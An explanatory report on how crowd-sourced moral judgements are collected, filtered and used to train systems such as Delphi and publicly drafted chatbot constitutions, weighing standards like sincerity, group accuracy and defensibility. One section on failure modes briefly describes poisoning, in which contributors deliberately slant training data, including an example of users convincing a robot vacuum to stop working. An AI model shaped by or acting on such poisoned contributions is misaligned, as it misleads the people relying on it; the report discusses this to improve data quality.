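# Controlling the credibility of crowd-sourced data used to train moral knowledge bases

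## What moral knowledge bases are and who writes them

A moral knowledge base is a structured collection of moral statements or judgements that a machine learns from or consults. A typical entry is a short judgement about everyday life, such as "it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning". Researchers use these collections to train language models to predict moral judgements, and to test whether a chatbot's opinions resemble the public's. The largest hold more than a million entries, which is too many for a panel of ethicists to write, so their makers rely on crowds.

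Contributors are the people who supply the entries. Some are paid workers on online job marketplaces, some are volunteers or forum users, and in a few projects they are bloggers who don't know that anyone is collecting their sentences. Each item they supply is a contribution, which can be a written norm, a description of a case, or a judgement on a case. Its credibility is how far someone can rely on it for the purpose the knowledge base serves. In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, Rzepka and Araki (2014) listed "the credibility of crowd" as one of two main dilemmas for a machine that learns morals from the internet, and asked whether most of us are really correct.

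*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for asking a crowd for moral judgements instead of writing principles down. First, machines apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as they do when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings. Second, scientists who pick the principles put their own values into the machine, and a large and varied crowd would dilute those values. The idea of asking a crowd goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 showing many cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements. The paper adds that the examples must be numerous and carefully curated. Buying many examples is easier than curating them.

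### From a worker's rule to a model's answer

The blender rule comes from Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset. Its makers collected about 104,000 everyday situations from the *Dear Abby* advice column, two Reddit forums and a corpus of very short stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, read the situations and wrote rules of thumb about them. Each rule joins a judgement ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am"). Workers also labelled the rules for twelve attributes, such as whether the action is good or bad, how much cultural pressure surrounds it and whether it is legal. The dataset contains 292,000 rules. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues point out in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) that most of the rules have labels from only one annotator each.

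In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) merged the rules from Social Chemistry with four other datasets to create Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. They used it to train Delphi, a language model that takes a description of an act and returns a moral verdict.

Delphi's developers used each rule more than once. From the action "change plans if there's a good reason", they made four examples: the action alone, the action as a question, and each of these with its background story. All four have the answer "It's okay". The developers also generated opposites of whole rules semi-automatically. For example, they paired the rule that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend with its opposite, that turning them down is wrong, and trained Delphi to answer yes to the first and no to the second. Norm Bank holds about five examples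 for every rule in Social Chemistry, so one worker's hasty judgement appears, on average, five times.

A contribution also changes meaning when it becomes training data. Each worker wrote down what seemed true to them in response to one story. The yes-or-no examples made from these statements train Delphi to predict whether "general society" agrees, even though nobody polled the public about them.

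Delphi can then judge acts that no contributor described. Given "mowing the lawn late at night", it outputs "It's rude", but when "if you live in the middle of nowhere" is added, it outputs "It's okay". Jiang and colleagues present both as situations outside Norm Bank, so the model has generalised, presumably from entries like the one about the blender. This makes a faulty contribution hard to trace, because a wrong verdict about lawnmowers may not come from an entry about lawnmowers.

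### The forms a contribution takes

Contributors have much less freedom when they label a ready-made case than when they write a rule. In the part of the ETHICS dataset that Norm Bank uses, they judge whether a scenario of one or two sentences is acceptable or unacceptable. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, workers read social media posts and mark whether they are offensive, whether the writer meant to offend and which group the post targets. Moral Stories allows a degree of freedom between labelling a case and writing a rule. A worker receives a norm and writes a short story around it, with one action that follows the norm and is automatically labelled "good", and one that breaks it and is labelled "bad".

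Forum verdicts come from people who were not hired to give them. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters use set abbreviations to vote that the poster is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story lacks information. In one anecdote, the poster shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. The median anecdote drew eight verdicts. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, to keep the votes more independent, though voters can still read other comments first. Of 625 raw posts they checked by hand, 56% were unusable, for instance because the poster had deleted the post or a moderator had written it, so the data needed heavy cleaning.

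Bloggers whose sentences end up in a moral knowledge base may never have meant to judge anything. Rzepka and Araki's program takes a phrase such as "to poison a dog", finds Japanese sentences online that contain it, and analyses the sentences on either side. It counts the good and bad things that happen after the act, using lists of words for emotions and for social consequences such as praise and punishment, then scores the act from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). An earlier version adopted a judgement only where more than two thirds of the people agreed. The contributors are mostly anonymous, and no one can test them or ask what they meant.

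The most structured form stores a norm as a behaviour, its context and an evaluation. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms in this form and is separate from the similarly named Commonsense Norm Bank. Workers were given a behaviour and a setting, and described circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Drinking coffee in a café is appropriate for a customer but not for a barista on shift. Small details can overturn a norm, even when their combined effect can't be predicted from each detail alone. For example, waiters may drink soda, and so may people at work, but a waiter at work may not.

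This form helps with credibility because two contributors who seem to contradict each other have often just pictured different scenes, and the contradiction goes away once both write the scene down. However, the crowd supplied only part of the content, since Ziems and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to propose the roles in each setting and the behaviours that workers then judged.

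### What went into Commonsense Norm Bank

The counts that Jiang and colleagues published in 2021 show how unevenly the five source datasets fill the collection.

| Source dataset | What contributors supplied | Examples in Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules of thumb and labels on them | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Actions that follow or break a given norm | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Comparisons of two actions | 28,296 |
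| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Labels on social media posts | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Labels on short scenarios | 20,948 |
| Total | | 1,670,620 |

Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples in Norm Bank. Moral Stories also takes its norms from Social Chemistry, so about 95% of Norm Bank, counting both datasets, comes from the same set of rules. If a Social Chemistry worker wrote a bad norm, Moral Stories labels the action that follows it "good" and the action that breaks it "bad".

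Jiang and colleagues used the crowd's judgements "as is". They reworded and multiplied the examples but did not ask anyone to judge the original items again. They write in the journal version that they had no direct access to the original annotator pools, so by then they could not have gone back to those annotators. They also decline to endorse the judgements as correct, and describe the contributors as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

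Any flaws in Social Chemistry have therefore spread to other research. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions and to make dialogue systems safer. Galarnyk and colleagues used 400 Social Chemistry rules as an evaluation set, comparing the answers of 11 language models with those of the original annotators. Such an evaluation treats the crowd's most frequent answer as correct, so a flaw in the crowd can make a sound model look wrong. The crowd's answers can also become outdated, since the annotators answered between November 2019 and May 2020 and the models in August 2024.

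A newer method collects cases from the users of a finished system. The public demonstration of Delphi drew millions of queries, and Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of them for an improved model, Delphi+. Many of these concerned gender, race or other social identities. At least three paid annotators judged each query by reviewing Delphi's answer and correcting it if they thought it wrong. A weakness of this design is that an inattentive annotator who changes nothing can't be distinguished from one who agrees with the model.

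Commercial chatbots learn moral judgements mostly from preference data, in which raters compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. Few of these comparisons are explicitly about ethics, but choosing between a blunt answer and a kind one, or between helping and refusing, is still a moral judgement. Some developers have also asked the public to propose or vote on the written rules that a model learns to follow, and a single accepted rule can affect many answers.

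### Three ways a contribution fails

The simplest failure is carelessness. A worker may skim the story and click an answer to collect the fee, or misread a negation and label the opposite of what they think. Such errors are often scattered, so if several people label each item, aggregation (combining their answers into one entry) can cancel many of them. Most rules in Social Chemistry had only one annotator, so aggregation can't correct their errors.

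Deliberate manipulation is different because its errors are all biased in the same direction. Poisoning means placing false or slanted contributions in training data to change what a model learns. Rzepka and Araki imagined a household version in which mischievous users tell a robot vacuum cleaner that dust is called "people" and that it is "killing people now", until the robot concludes that it should not operate at all. A manipulator can read the instructions closely and pass every attention check, so careful work is not evidence of good faith.

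Other contributors are attentive and honest but differ from the people the knowledge base is supposed to describe. Ziems and colleagues found two honest annotators who disagreed about whether Cambodians normally honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year. One, who probably knew the Cambodian custom of Pithi Srang Preah, marked the behaviour as normal. The other, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. If most of the crowd had resembled the second annotator, a majority vote would have recorded a falsehood about Cambodia and discarded the informed answer. This problem leads to errors like Delphi's output that eating with the left hand is normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people regard it as unclean and offensive.

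All of these cases look the same from the answers alone, because each produces a contribution that departs from the others or from the truth. The remedies have little in common. Better instructions and attention checks reduce carelessness, but they don't fix a crowd drawn from the wrong population. That requires different contributors, and a filter that removes whoever disagrees with the majority will make the problem worse.

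### Why moral items have no answer key

Most quality-control methods were developed for tasks with a right answer, where disagreement is a fair sign of error. If workers are marking which photographs contain a dog, for example, the employer can include test questions, whose answers are fixed in advance, and drop the workers who get them wrong.

To describe how moral cases differ, Lourie and colleagues assume that a fixed share of the community would choose each possible verdict on a case, and they treat the collected votes as random draws from those shares. Nearly everyone would choose the same verdict on what they call a clean-cut case, but the community splits on a divisive one, so even an oracle that knew the exact shares could not say what the next person would answer.

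A hypothetical example shows how this affects a filter. Suppose one contributor in ten answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and the other nine answer sincerely. If the sincere contributors split 99 to 1, someone who gives the rarer answer has about an 85% chance of being a coin-tosser. If they split 60 to 40, that chance is about 12%, barely above the 10% rate among all contributors. A rule that drops dissenters works well in the first case, but in the second, about seven of every eight people it removes are sincere.

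Annotators can disagree far more than that about real moral items. Fifty people labelled each of the 400 rules that Galarnyk and colleagues used, and their agreement was −0.032, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This statistic can be low when most answers fall into one or two options, so it may overstate the disagreement. Still, the annotators disagreed on a question that has a factual answer, since they were estimating what share of people would agree with each rule rather than giving their own moral opinions.

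One way to limit disagreement is to ask only questions on which people are likely to agree. ETHICS uses scenarios chosen to avoid dividing people and excludes subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This provides something close to an answer key, but it leaves out the cases on which a machine most needs guidance.

Someone has to decide what makes a contribution to a moral knowledge base correct. Under a descriptive standard, a contribution is correct if it accurately reports what a person or group believes, and under a prescriptive standard, it is correct if the moral claim it makes is defensible. For example, an accurate report that the neighbours look down on homeless people meets the descriptive standard, but the attitude it reports may well fail the prescriptive one.

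## Deciding what counts as a credible contribution

"Descriptive" and "prescriptive" are too broad to build a filter on. A descriptive standard can concern one person's view or a whole group's norm, and an honest contributor can report their own view correctly while getting the group's norm wrong. Some researchers also want something between description and prescription, namely the judgement that people would reach after learning the facts and thinking the case over. That makes four standards:

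- Sincerity: the contributor reports their own view.
- Group accuracy: the entry correctly reports a group's norm.
- Defensibility: good reasons support the moral claim.
- Reflective endorsement: the contributor would still hold the view when informed and after reflection.

*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (Olson and Forbus, 2024) mentions a remorseless meat-eater who says that eating animals is wrong only because vegans are listening. If the sentence "eating animals is wrong" ends up in a moral knowledge base, it fails on sincerity because the speaker doesn't believe it. Its group accuracy depends on the group, since it correctly reports the norm of the vegans at the table but misreports that of almost any national population. Its defensibility doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty. Philosophers have argued for and against the claim, so a reviewer's verdict will depend on which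 arguments the reviewer accepts. Reflective endorsement can't be judged without investigation, because the speaker might change his mind after a day in a slaughterhouse, or he might already know all the facts and be unmoved.

The right standard depends on what the knowledge base is for. A program that predicts whether a remark will offend people in a particular town needs entries that accurately describe the town's norms, including norms that the program's designers dislike. A household robot that acts on the entries needs them to be defensible. Collecting contributions under one standard and using them under another causes problems.

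### From moral trust to sincerity

Olson and Forbus build systems that learn norms from what people say, and they have changed their standard for credibility. Their 2021 system weighted speakers by "moral trust", so it discounted people whose moral judgement seemed poor. In their 2024 paper, they explain that this system could not learn the norms of an immoral population because it would trust the members too little.

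Suppose 80 of 100 villagers sincerely say it's fine to shun a local minority, and 20 say it's wrong. If a system assigns a trust score of 0.1 to each of the 80 and 0.9 to each of the 20, a simple weighted vote comes out 18 to 8 that shunning is wrong. The system would then record that the village condemns shunning, which would mislead anyone trying to predict how the villagers treat the minority. The same scores make sense if the aim is to find out whether shunning is wrong, and Olson and Forbus still consider moral trust valuable for that purpose.

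Olson and Forbus's 2024 theory replaces moral trust with the chance that speakers are saying what they really believe. In their example, your friend Mary has moved to the island of an imaginary people, the Flarps, and whispers to you in the library that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on their shoes. Olson and Forbus rate the reliability of Mary's statement at 0.9 and Demarcus's at only 0.3, because he spoke under pressure. They combine the two statements with belief functions, a way of adding up uncertain evidence, and the learner remains fairly sure that the Flarps don't require shoes.

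It's hard for an observer to check whether someone is sincere. A learner can't rely on whom Mary praises or scolds, because people often hold a norm without enforcing it, or enforce one they don't hold. Olson and Forbus propose that listeners estimate a speaker's sincerity by asking how often they themselves would tell the truth in the same situation. They admit that a machine has no such experience. A survey designer does, and can judge how candid people are likely to be on an anonymous form or in front of their employer. The weight given to an answer would then depend on the situation as well as the person, since Demarcus would deserve more trust with his boss out of the room. Olson and Forbus explain the appeal of secret ballots in the same way.

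Even perfect sincerity doesn't establish a group's norm. The theory infers the Flarps' belief from Mary's by assuming that a belief of one member is a belief of the group. This assumption is weak for a divided population. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that it could lead to prejudice, because their model groups people who have said nothing with people who have spoken. They suggest requiring testimony from everyone whom an entry describes. That could work for a family, but for a country the builders would need a representative sample.

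Olson and Forbus also warn against letting norms learned this way guide an AI system's actions without explicit guardrails, such as moral axioms that contributions cannot overturn.

### Whether a model can describe without prescribing

Delphi, the model trained on Commonsense Norm Bank, uses reports of what contributors believed to produce verdicts on new acts. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that this makes Delphi prescriptive, whatever its developers intend.

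They first grant, for the sake of argument, that Norm Bank is a fair sample of what people think. It would then be a tool for measuring opinion, and its makers should justify it by comparing it with surveys and other established methods. But Delphi's developers used this descriptive data to build a system that makes judgements. To judge an act is to rank it as better or worse than the alternatives, which is a claim about what ought to happen.

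Disagreement in the data also has a different meaning when a system issues verdicts. Conflicting judgements are expected and informative in a description of a population, but here they are contradictions, which the model settles in favour of the common answer. Talat and colleagues contrast this with a famous contest in which the average guess at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. Anyone can check that answer by weighing the ox, but no such measurement exists for a moral question. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model that learned the average view there could output the prejudice as a moral verdict. Societies have corrected such views through argument and dissent, which a verdict computed from past opinions does not allow for.

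Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from thousands of people since 1981 and reports the dominant answers by country or region. The social scientists who run the survey don't endorse those answers, and people can read Delphi's outputs the same way. Treating the dominant opinion as binding requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer.

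The comparison would be stronger if Delphi's outputs looked like survey results. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the descriptive claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the prescriptive claim that abandoning babies is bad. Delphi's outputs leave out the "people think". A user who types in an act and reads "It's wrong" can't see whose opinion this is or how many people share it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, a disclaimer appeared on Delphi's public website within days of its launch, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions. Such warnings may make users more careful, but stating which population holds the view and what share of it agrees would turn the output into a description.

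Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgements cannot be combined into a prescriptive system. Jiang and colleagues draw on Rawls, who came to think that moral theory must "work from both ends". Principles of justice correct widely held judgements, and those judgements also correct the principles, until the two fit together in what he called reflective equilibrium. The process normally starts from conflicting judgements, much as scientists start from conflicting measurements. This is a good answer to the objection about using conflicting judgements as inputs, but it doesn't justify the system's outputs. In their later paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not complete both ends of the process.

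If many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often closer to the truth than a single guess. Jiang and colleagues, who take no side on whether objective moral truth exists, suggest that people who believe in it could see averaged moral judgements the same way. Averaging helps with marbles when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that most people share, such as a majority prejudice.

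### Correcting the crowd selectively

Delphi's developers challenged some of the crowd's judgements. To test for bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about socio-economic groups such as poor or homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the answers counted as biased may therefore have accurately described an unequal world. Such an answer can be correct by the standard of group accuracy but biased by the standard of defensibility.

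Delphi+, the version with extra training on users' questions, disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements. Jiang and colleagues say that choosing identity-related questions approximates a top-down correction, since the crowd still supplied the answers. They acknowledge that their evaluation uses prescriptive standards, and point out that the Universal Declaration already excludes the opinion of anyone who supports slavery.

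Few people would object to that exclusion. But crowd data can't show which majority opinions need correcting, so developers tend to correct the prejudices they already recognise. Tests for racial and gender bias are common, while tests for bias against animals are rare. If most contributors think eating meat is fine, developers will usually leave that view uncorrected, although some philosophers consider it a serious prejudice. The model therefore reflects the crowd's opinions except where the developers disagreed and substituted their own. Users can't tell whose opinion they are getting unless the developers publish each correction and the principle behind it.

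### Public principles for a chatbot

Some projects ask people directly how an AI system should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. They wanted to base a constitution, a written set of principles that a language model learns to follow, on the views of the American public. The 1,002 participants, adults chosen to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography, proposed principles and voted on them through Polis, an online deliberation platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

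After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of the number submitted. The organisers had set the grounds for removal in advance: duplication, nonsense, hateful or offensive content, irrelevance, and unintelligible wording. Removing a duplicate loses little, because participants can still vote for the surviving copy. Removing a hateful statement is a prescriptive decision, since its author may have been sincere. The moderators also counted some unworkable statements as irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything and a new constitution would not change that. That is a sound reason to leave the principle out of the training, but the statement is still evidence of what someone wanted from AI.

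Where possible, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The new sentence fits the format but is narrower, because the original would also protect people who aren't users.

To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, of which they found two. They estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities to get a score called group-aware consensus:

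GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. A statement with 97% support in A and 66% in B has about 87% support overall but scores 0.64. A statement with 86% support in both groups has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be accepted. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% in each to be accepted.

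Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off for practical rather than moral reasons. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, matching the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the existing training method would work and the two resulting models would be comparable.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, though it otherwise treats the process as a step towards more democratic AI. The paper is right that unpopular principles stand no chance, but a bare majority is not enough either. The smaller group, about a third of the participants, could block a principle by opposing it together, although a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not.

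The constitution comes closest to the standard of group accuracy, although the group is narrower than the American public. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI after trouble with the data in pilot runs. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and mathematics. This is evidence that the public's principles were usable, but it doesn't establish that the model behaves as the public wants, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure.

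### Asking which value is wiser

When someone votes for "The AI should be fun", it's hard to know what they care about. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticize Collective Constitutional AI for this. They list other statements it surfaced, such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should not give advice", and conclude that the process finds agreement on arbitrary comments. Two people who vote for the same comment may have quite different values in mind.

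Under one definition, which follows the philosopher Charles Taylor, a value is a criterion that people use in making choices and that matters to them for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate. Intimacy reflects a value, while being open is a practical requirement.

Klingefjord and colleagues use a chatbot to interview each participant about a specific request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. The chatbot tries to find out what the participant thinks a good answer should attend to, beyond slogans like "pro-choice", and records this on a "values card". One card was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another was about helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.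 Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their answers form a moral graph, in which each link runs from one value to another that participants consider wiser in a given context.

A trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans covered three deliberately divisive requests. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

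This comes closer to reflective endorsement than an ordinary vote, because participants first work out what they care about and then compare it with other people's values. They said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. But the crowd still judges wisdom, so a prejudice that most of its members share can shape the graph. The high approval figures show that participants accepted the process, which matters for its legitimacy, but people can feel well represented by a mistaken answer. The rise of experienced people's values is better evidence of wisdom, though it comes from only three requests.

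### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg propose correcting moral judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias. They aim to reach idealised judgements, which people would make without these sources of error.

Contributors might be asked which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Someone who doesn't know that one patient is unlikely to survive the operation is ignorant of a relevant fact, which the researchers can supply. Someone who has mixed up the two patients is confused, and a clearer description may help. Someone who favours a patient of their own race is biased, so the researchers can remove race from the description. They can then ask again and see whether the answer changes. Predicting the corrected answer with a statistical model is cheaper, but the resulting entry may be a judgement that no contributor made.

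Correcting for ignorance is fairly uncontroversial, because people can usually agree on the facts. But to correct for bias, researchers must first decide which features of a case should count. The Moral Machine, an online platform where millions of people judged unavoidable accidents involving driverless cars, shows how hard this can be. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article in Behavioral Scientist by the team behind the platform, reports that the public largely approved of sparing children at the cost of the elderly. A German commission of experts in ethics, technology and law had rejected any discrimination by age. Researchers should hide the victims' ages if the commission is right, but doing so removes a morally relevant fact if the public is right. An idealised judgement therefore still depends on the designer's prescriptive choice about what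 to correct.

Researchers can't always leave that choice to experts either. The same commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The Moral Machine team thinks these recommendations conflict, and suggests that policymakers could use public preferences as a tiebreaker in such cases. However, the team doesn't want engineers to build the raw preferences into cars, partly because visitors to its website were not a representative sample.

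### Checks that fit each standard

Each standard justifies some ways of filtering contributions and makes others inappropriate.

| Standard | Suitable checks | Unsuitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Offer privacy; test attention; look for pressure or incentives to lie | Remove views because they are rare or offensive |
| Group accuracy | Confirm who belongs to the group; sample it fairly; compare entries with surveys or documented customs | Weight speakers by how moral they seem |
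| Defensibility | Compare entries with stated principles; examine the reasons; look for contradictions | Treat majority agreement as proof |
| Reflective endorsement | Supply missing facts; clarify the case; ask again after reflection | Treat a hasty first answer as final |

Checks for contradictions need particular care because people don't always accept what their own principles imply. Olson and Forbus describe a population that believes harming people is impermissible and also knows that war involves harm. The population may not believe that war is impermissible, even though that seems to follow. A program that added that belief, or deleted one of the others to restore consistency, would make a descriptive record less accurate. If the standard is defensibility or reflective endorsement, the inconsistency is worth raising with the contributors, who may revise their view of war or allow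 an exception to their principle about harm.

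## Recruiting, instructing and testing contributors

Builders who have settled on a standard still have to find people who can meet it, and this can take a lot of work. For NormBank, a collection of situational norms, Ziems and colleagues put contributors through an eligibility filter, a test and a supervised trial before the main task, and kept checking their work afterwards. NormBank's labels (expected, okay and unexpected) describe observable social life, not whether a behaviour is right. This makes checking easier, because a worker can be factually wrong about what patients usually do in a dentist's office.

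Two other projects took similar steps. For *The MORAL INTEGRITY CORPUS*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) had 186 workers read chatbot replies and write a moral rule relevant to each one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries chose their favourite of four chatbot answers.

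| Step | NormBank | Moral Integrity Corpus | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US workers with at least 100 past tasks and 98% acceptance | US workers | Residents of five countries with some English |
| Entry test | 5 of 6 questions right | 6 of 7 questions right | Ten training tasks |
| Trial | Three good submissions | Four correct submissions in a row | Attention tests and written reasons during training |
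| Checks in the main task | Flag for answers that hardly vary | Automatic checks on the text | Written reasons for 28% of annotations |
| Audit | Three random samples of 250 | An inspector reads the rules | Reviewers rate the reasons |

### Who may apply

An acceptance rate is the share of a worker's past tasks that employers approved. Requiring 98% is an easy way to keep out people with a record of bad work, but it relies on other employers' judgement of other tasks. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work that was rejected or unpaid, and notes that unclear instructions often cause rejections. A worker with 100 past tasks falls below NormBank's 98% threshold if three were rejected, so one employer with unclear instructions could be enough to exclude them.

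Workers who need to protect their acceptance rate also have a reason to please the employer. Díaz and colleagues report that workers tend to judge ambiguous tasks from the employer's standpoint. This does little harm when they are labelling photographs of dogs, but when they are answering moral questions, the employer gets their guess at its opinion instead of their own view.

Relevant experience may be a better qualification than a spotless record. Díaz and colleagues describe a project on Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Annotators with ties to those communities interpreted the images quite differently from graduate students in social work, even though the students had trained for the task. Similarly, asking contributors whether they had ever celebrated Cambodian New Year would have improved NormBank's entry on that holiday more than requiring any acceptance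 rate.

A quality check can exclude people, and software can hinder them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their moral judgement. Annotators for Community Alignment had to explain their choices in English, whatever language they were judging in, so that the company supplying the workers could audit the explanations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore not represent people in regions where nobody speaks English. Annotators over 55 also had trouble with the software, and many needed help over live video calls.

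### What the instructions should settle

Instructions have to tell contributors whether to give their own view or other people's. A person who reads "Is it wrong to skip a cousin's wedding?" could answer for themselves or for their family, and the two answers may differ. Community Alignment's instructions have the heading "Personal Opinion Only" and tell annotators to ignore what the company or other people might value. NormBank's instructions ask for what people would expect. Either approach is fine, but if the instructions leave the choice open, the dataset will mix the two kinds of answer and nobody can separate them later.

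Worked examples help contributors follow the format. NormBank's instructions include at least three for each label. The Moral Integrity Corpus shows workers good and bad rules side by side. In one example, the question is whether you would kill the love of your life for $1 million, and the chatbot replies that it would do it for the money. "It is wrong to kill someone" is an acceptable rule, but "$1 million is a lot of money" isn't, because it contains no judgement about right and wrong.

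Examples can also influence workers' moral judgments. Workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus could search Social Chemistry 101 for rules to use as models, and some may have adopted that dataset's moral outlook as well as its phrasing. Conflicting examples would reduce this risk by showing workers that opposing views are acceptable. Elsewhere in their paper, Ziems and colleagues list four rules about a chatbot that says it smokes marijuana, including "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs".

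### Testing applicants

NormBank's qualification test had six questions with two answers each, so someone guessing at random would get at least five right about 11% of the time. One was whether reading a book is "expected" of an airline passenger. The correct answer was no, because the instructions reserve "expected" for behaviour that is a duty or very likely. Another showed a draft entry saying that eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected if the diner is Jewish and Hindu and vegan and vegetarian. The facts about diet are right, but the draft should have used "or", because "and" limits the entry to a person who is all four at once.

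The strength of such a test is easy to calculate. Suppose it has five yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of four. Someone who gets each question right with probability *p* passes with probability

P(pass) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

where the first term covers five right answers and the second covers exactly four. A random guesser passes 18.75% of the time. A careful contributor who is right 95% of the time passes about 97.7% of the time. If guessers are 20% of applicants and the rest are careful, guessers are only about 4.6% of those who pass.

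The same test does harm if its questions cover contested moral issues, because it then filters applicants by opinion. Suppose the designers base the answer key on their own views, and a group of sincere, attentive applicants agrees with it only 70% of the time. About 53% of them pass. If this group is a fifth of all applicants, and everyone else is careful and shares the designers' views, the group makes up only about 12% of those who pass. The designers will see that some applicants failed, but not that their opinions were the reason.

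Making the test harder doesn't solve this.

| Test | Random guessers who pass | Careful contributors who share the designers' views | Careful contributors who agree with the key 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions, 4 needed | 18.8% | 97.7% | 52.8% |
| 5 questions, 5 needed | 3.1% | 77.4% | 16.8% |
| 10 questions, 8 needed | 5.5% | 98.8% | 38.3% |

The ten-question test stops more guessers than the first one and rejects fewer careful people who share the designers' views, so it is better by the usual measures. But both tests measure agreement with the answer key, which is the wrong thing to measure here. The longer test measures it more precisely, so it also excludes more of the dissenters.

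A test can avoid selecting contributors by moral outlook if it asks questions that people of any outlook would answer alike, such as what a label means or who did what in the story. The Moral Integrity Corpus nearly fails this standard. Its test asks which of six "moral foundations", or basic types of moral concern, best fits the rule "Lying is wrong", and the correct answer is loyalty. Many thoughtful people would say that lying is wrong because it harms someone or is unfair. However, the instructions mention lying in their definition of betrayal, the opposite of loyalty, so a careful reader can find the expected answer without believing it. If each of the six questions about foundations offered all six options, someone guessing would pass only about once in 5,500 attempts.

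### A supervised trial

People can pass a short test and still do the real task badly, so Ziems and colleagues added a trial round to both of their projects. For NormBank, they wrote between 75 and 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial submissions, and a worker joined the main task after three high-quality submissions. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, one of the researchers checked every trial submission, discussed mistakes with the worker by email, and wanted at least four correct submissions in a row.

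Requiring good submissions in a row lengthens the trial only slightly for reliable workers, but greatly for unreliable ones unless they improve. A worker whose submissions are good half the time, and who doesn't improve, needs six attempts on average to produce three good submissions, but 30 to produce four in a row. For a worker who gets nine in ten right, the averages are about three and five.

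Feedback has the same weakness as test questions. A reviewer improves the data by explaining that a rule is too vague to understand out of context. But if the reviewer also "corrects" a moral view, the worker learns the reviewer's view and may repeat it in hundreds of entries. Later agreement among the workers would then partly reflect their training. Reviewers can guard against this by commenting only on form and the facts of the case, and by keeping their comments for someone else to check.

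### Checks during the main task

Workers who were careful in the trial may rush later, when they no longer get feedback on each submission. Several automatic checks can detect this, but each misses different cases.

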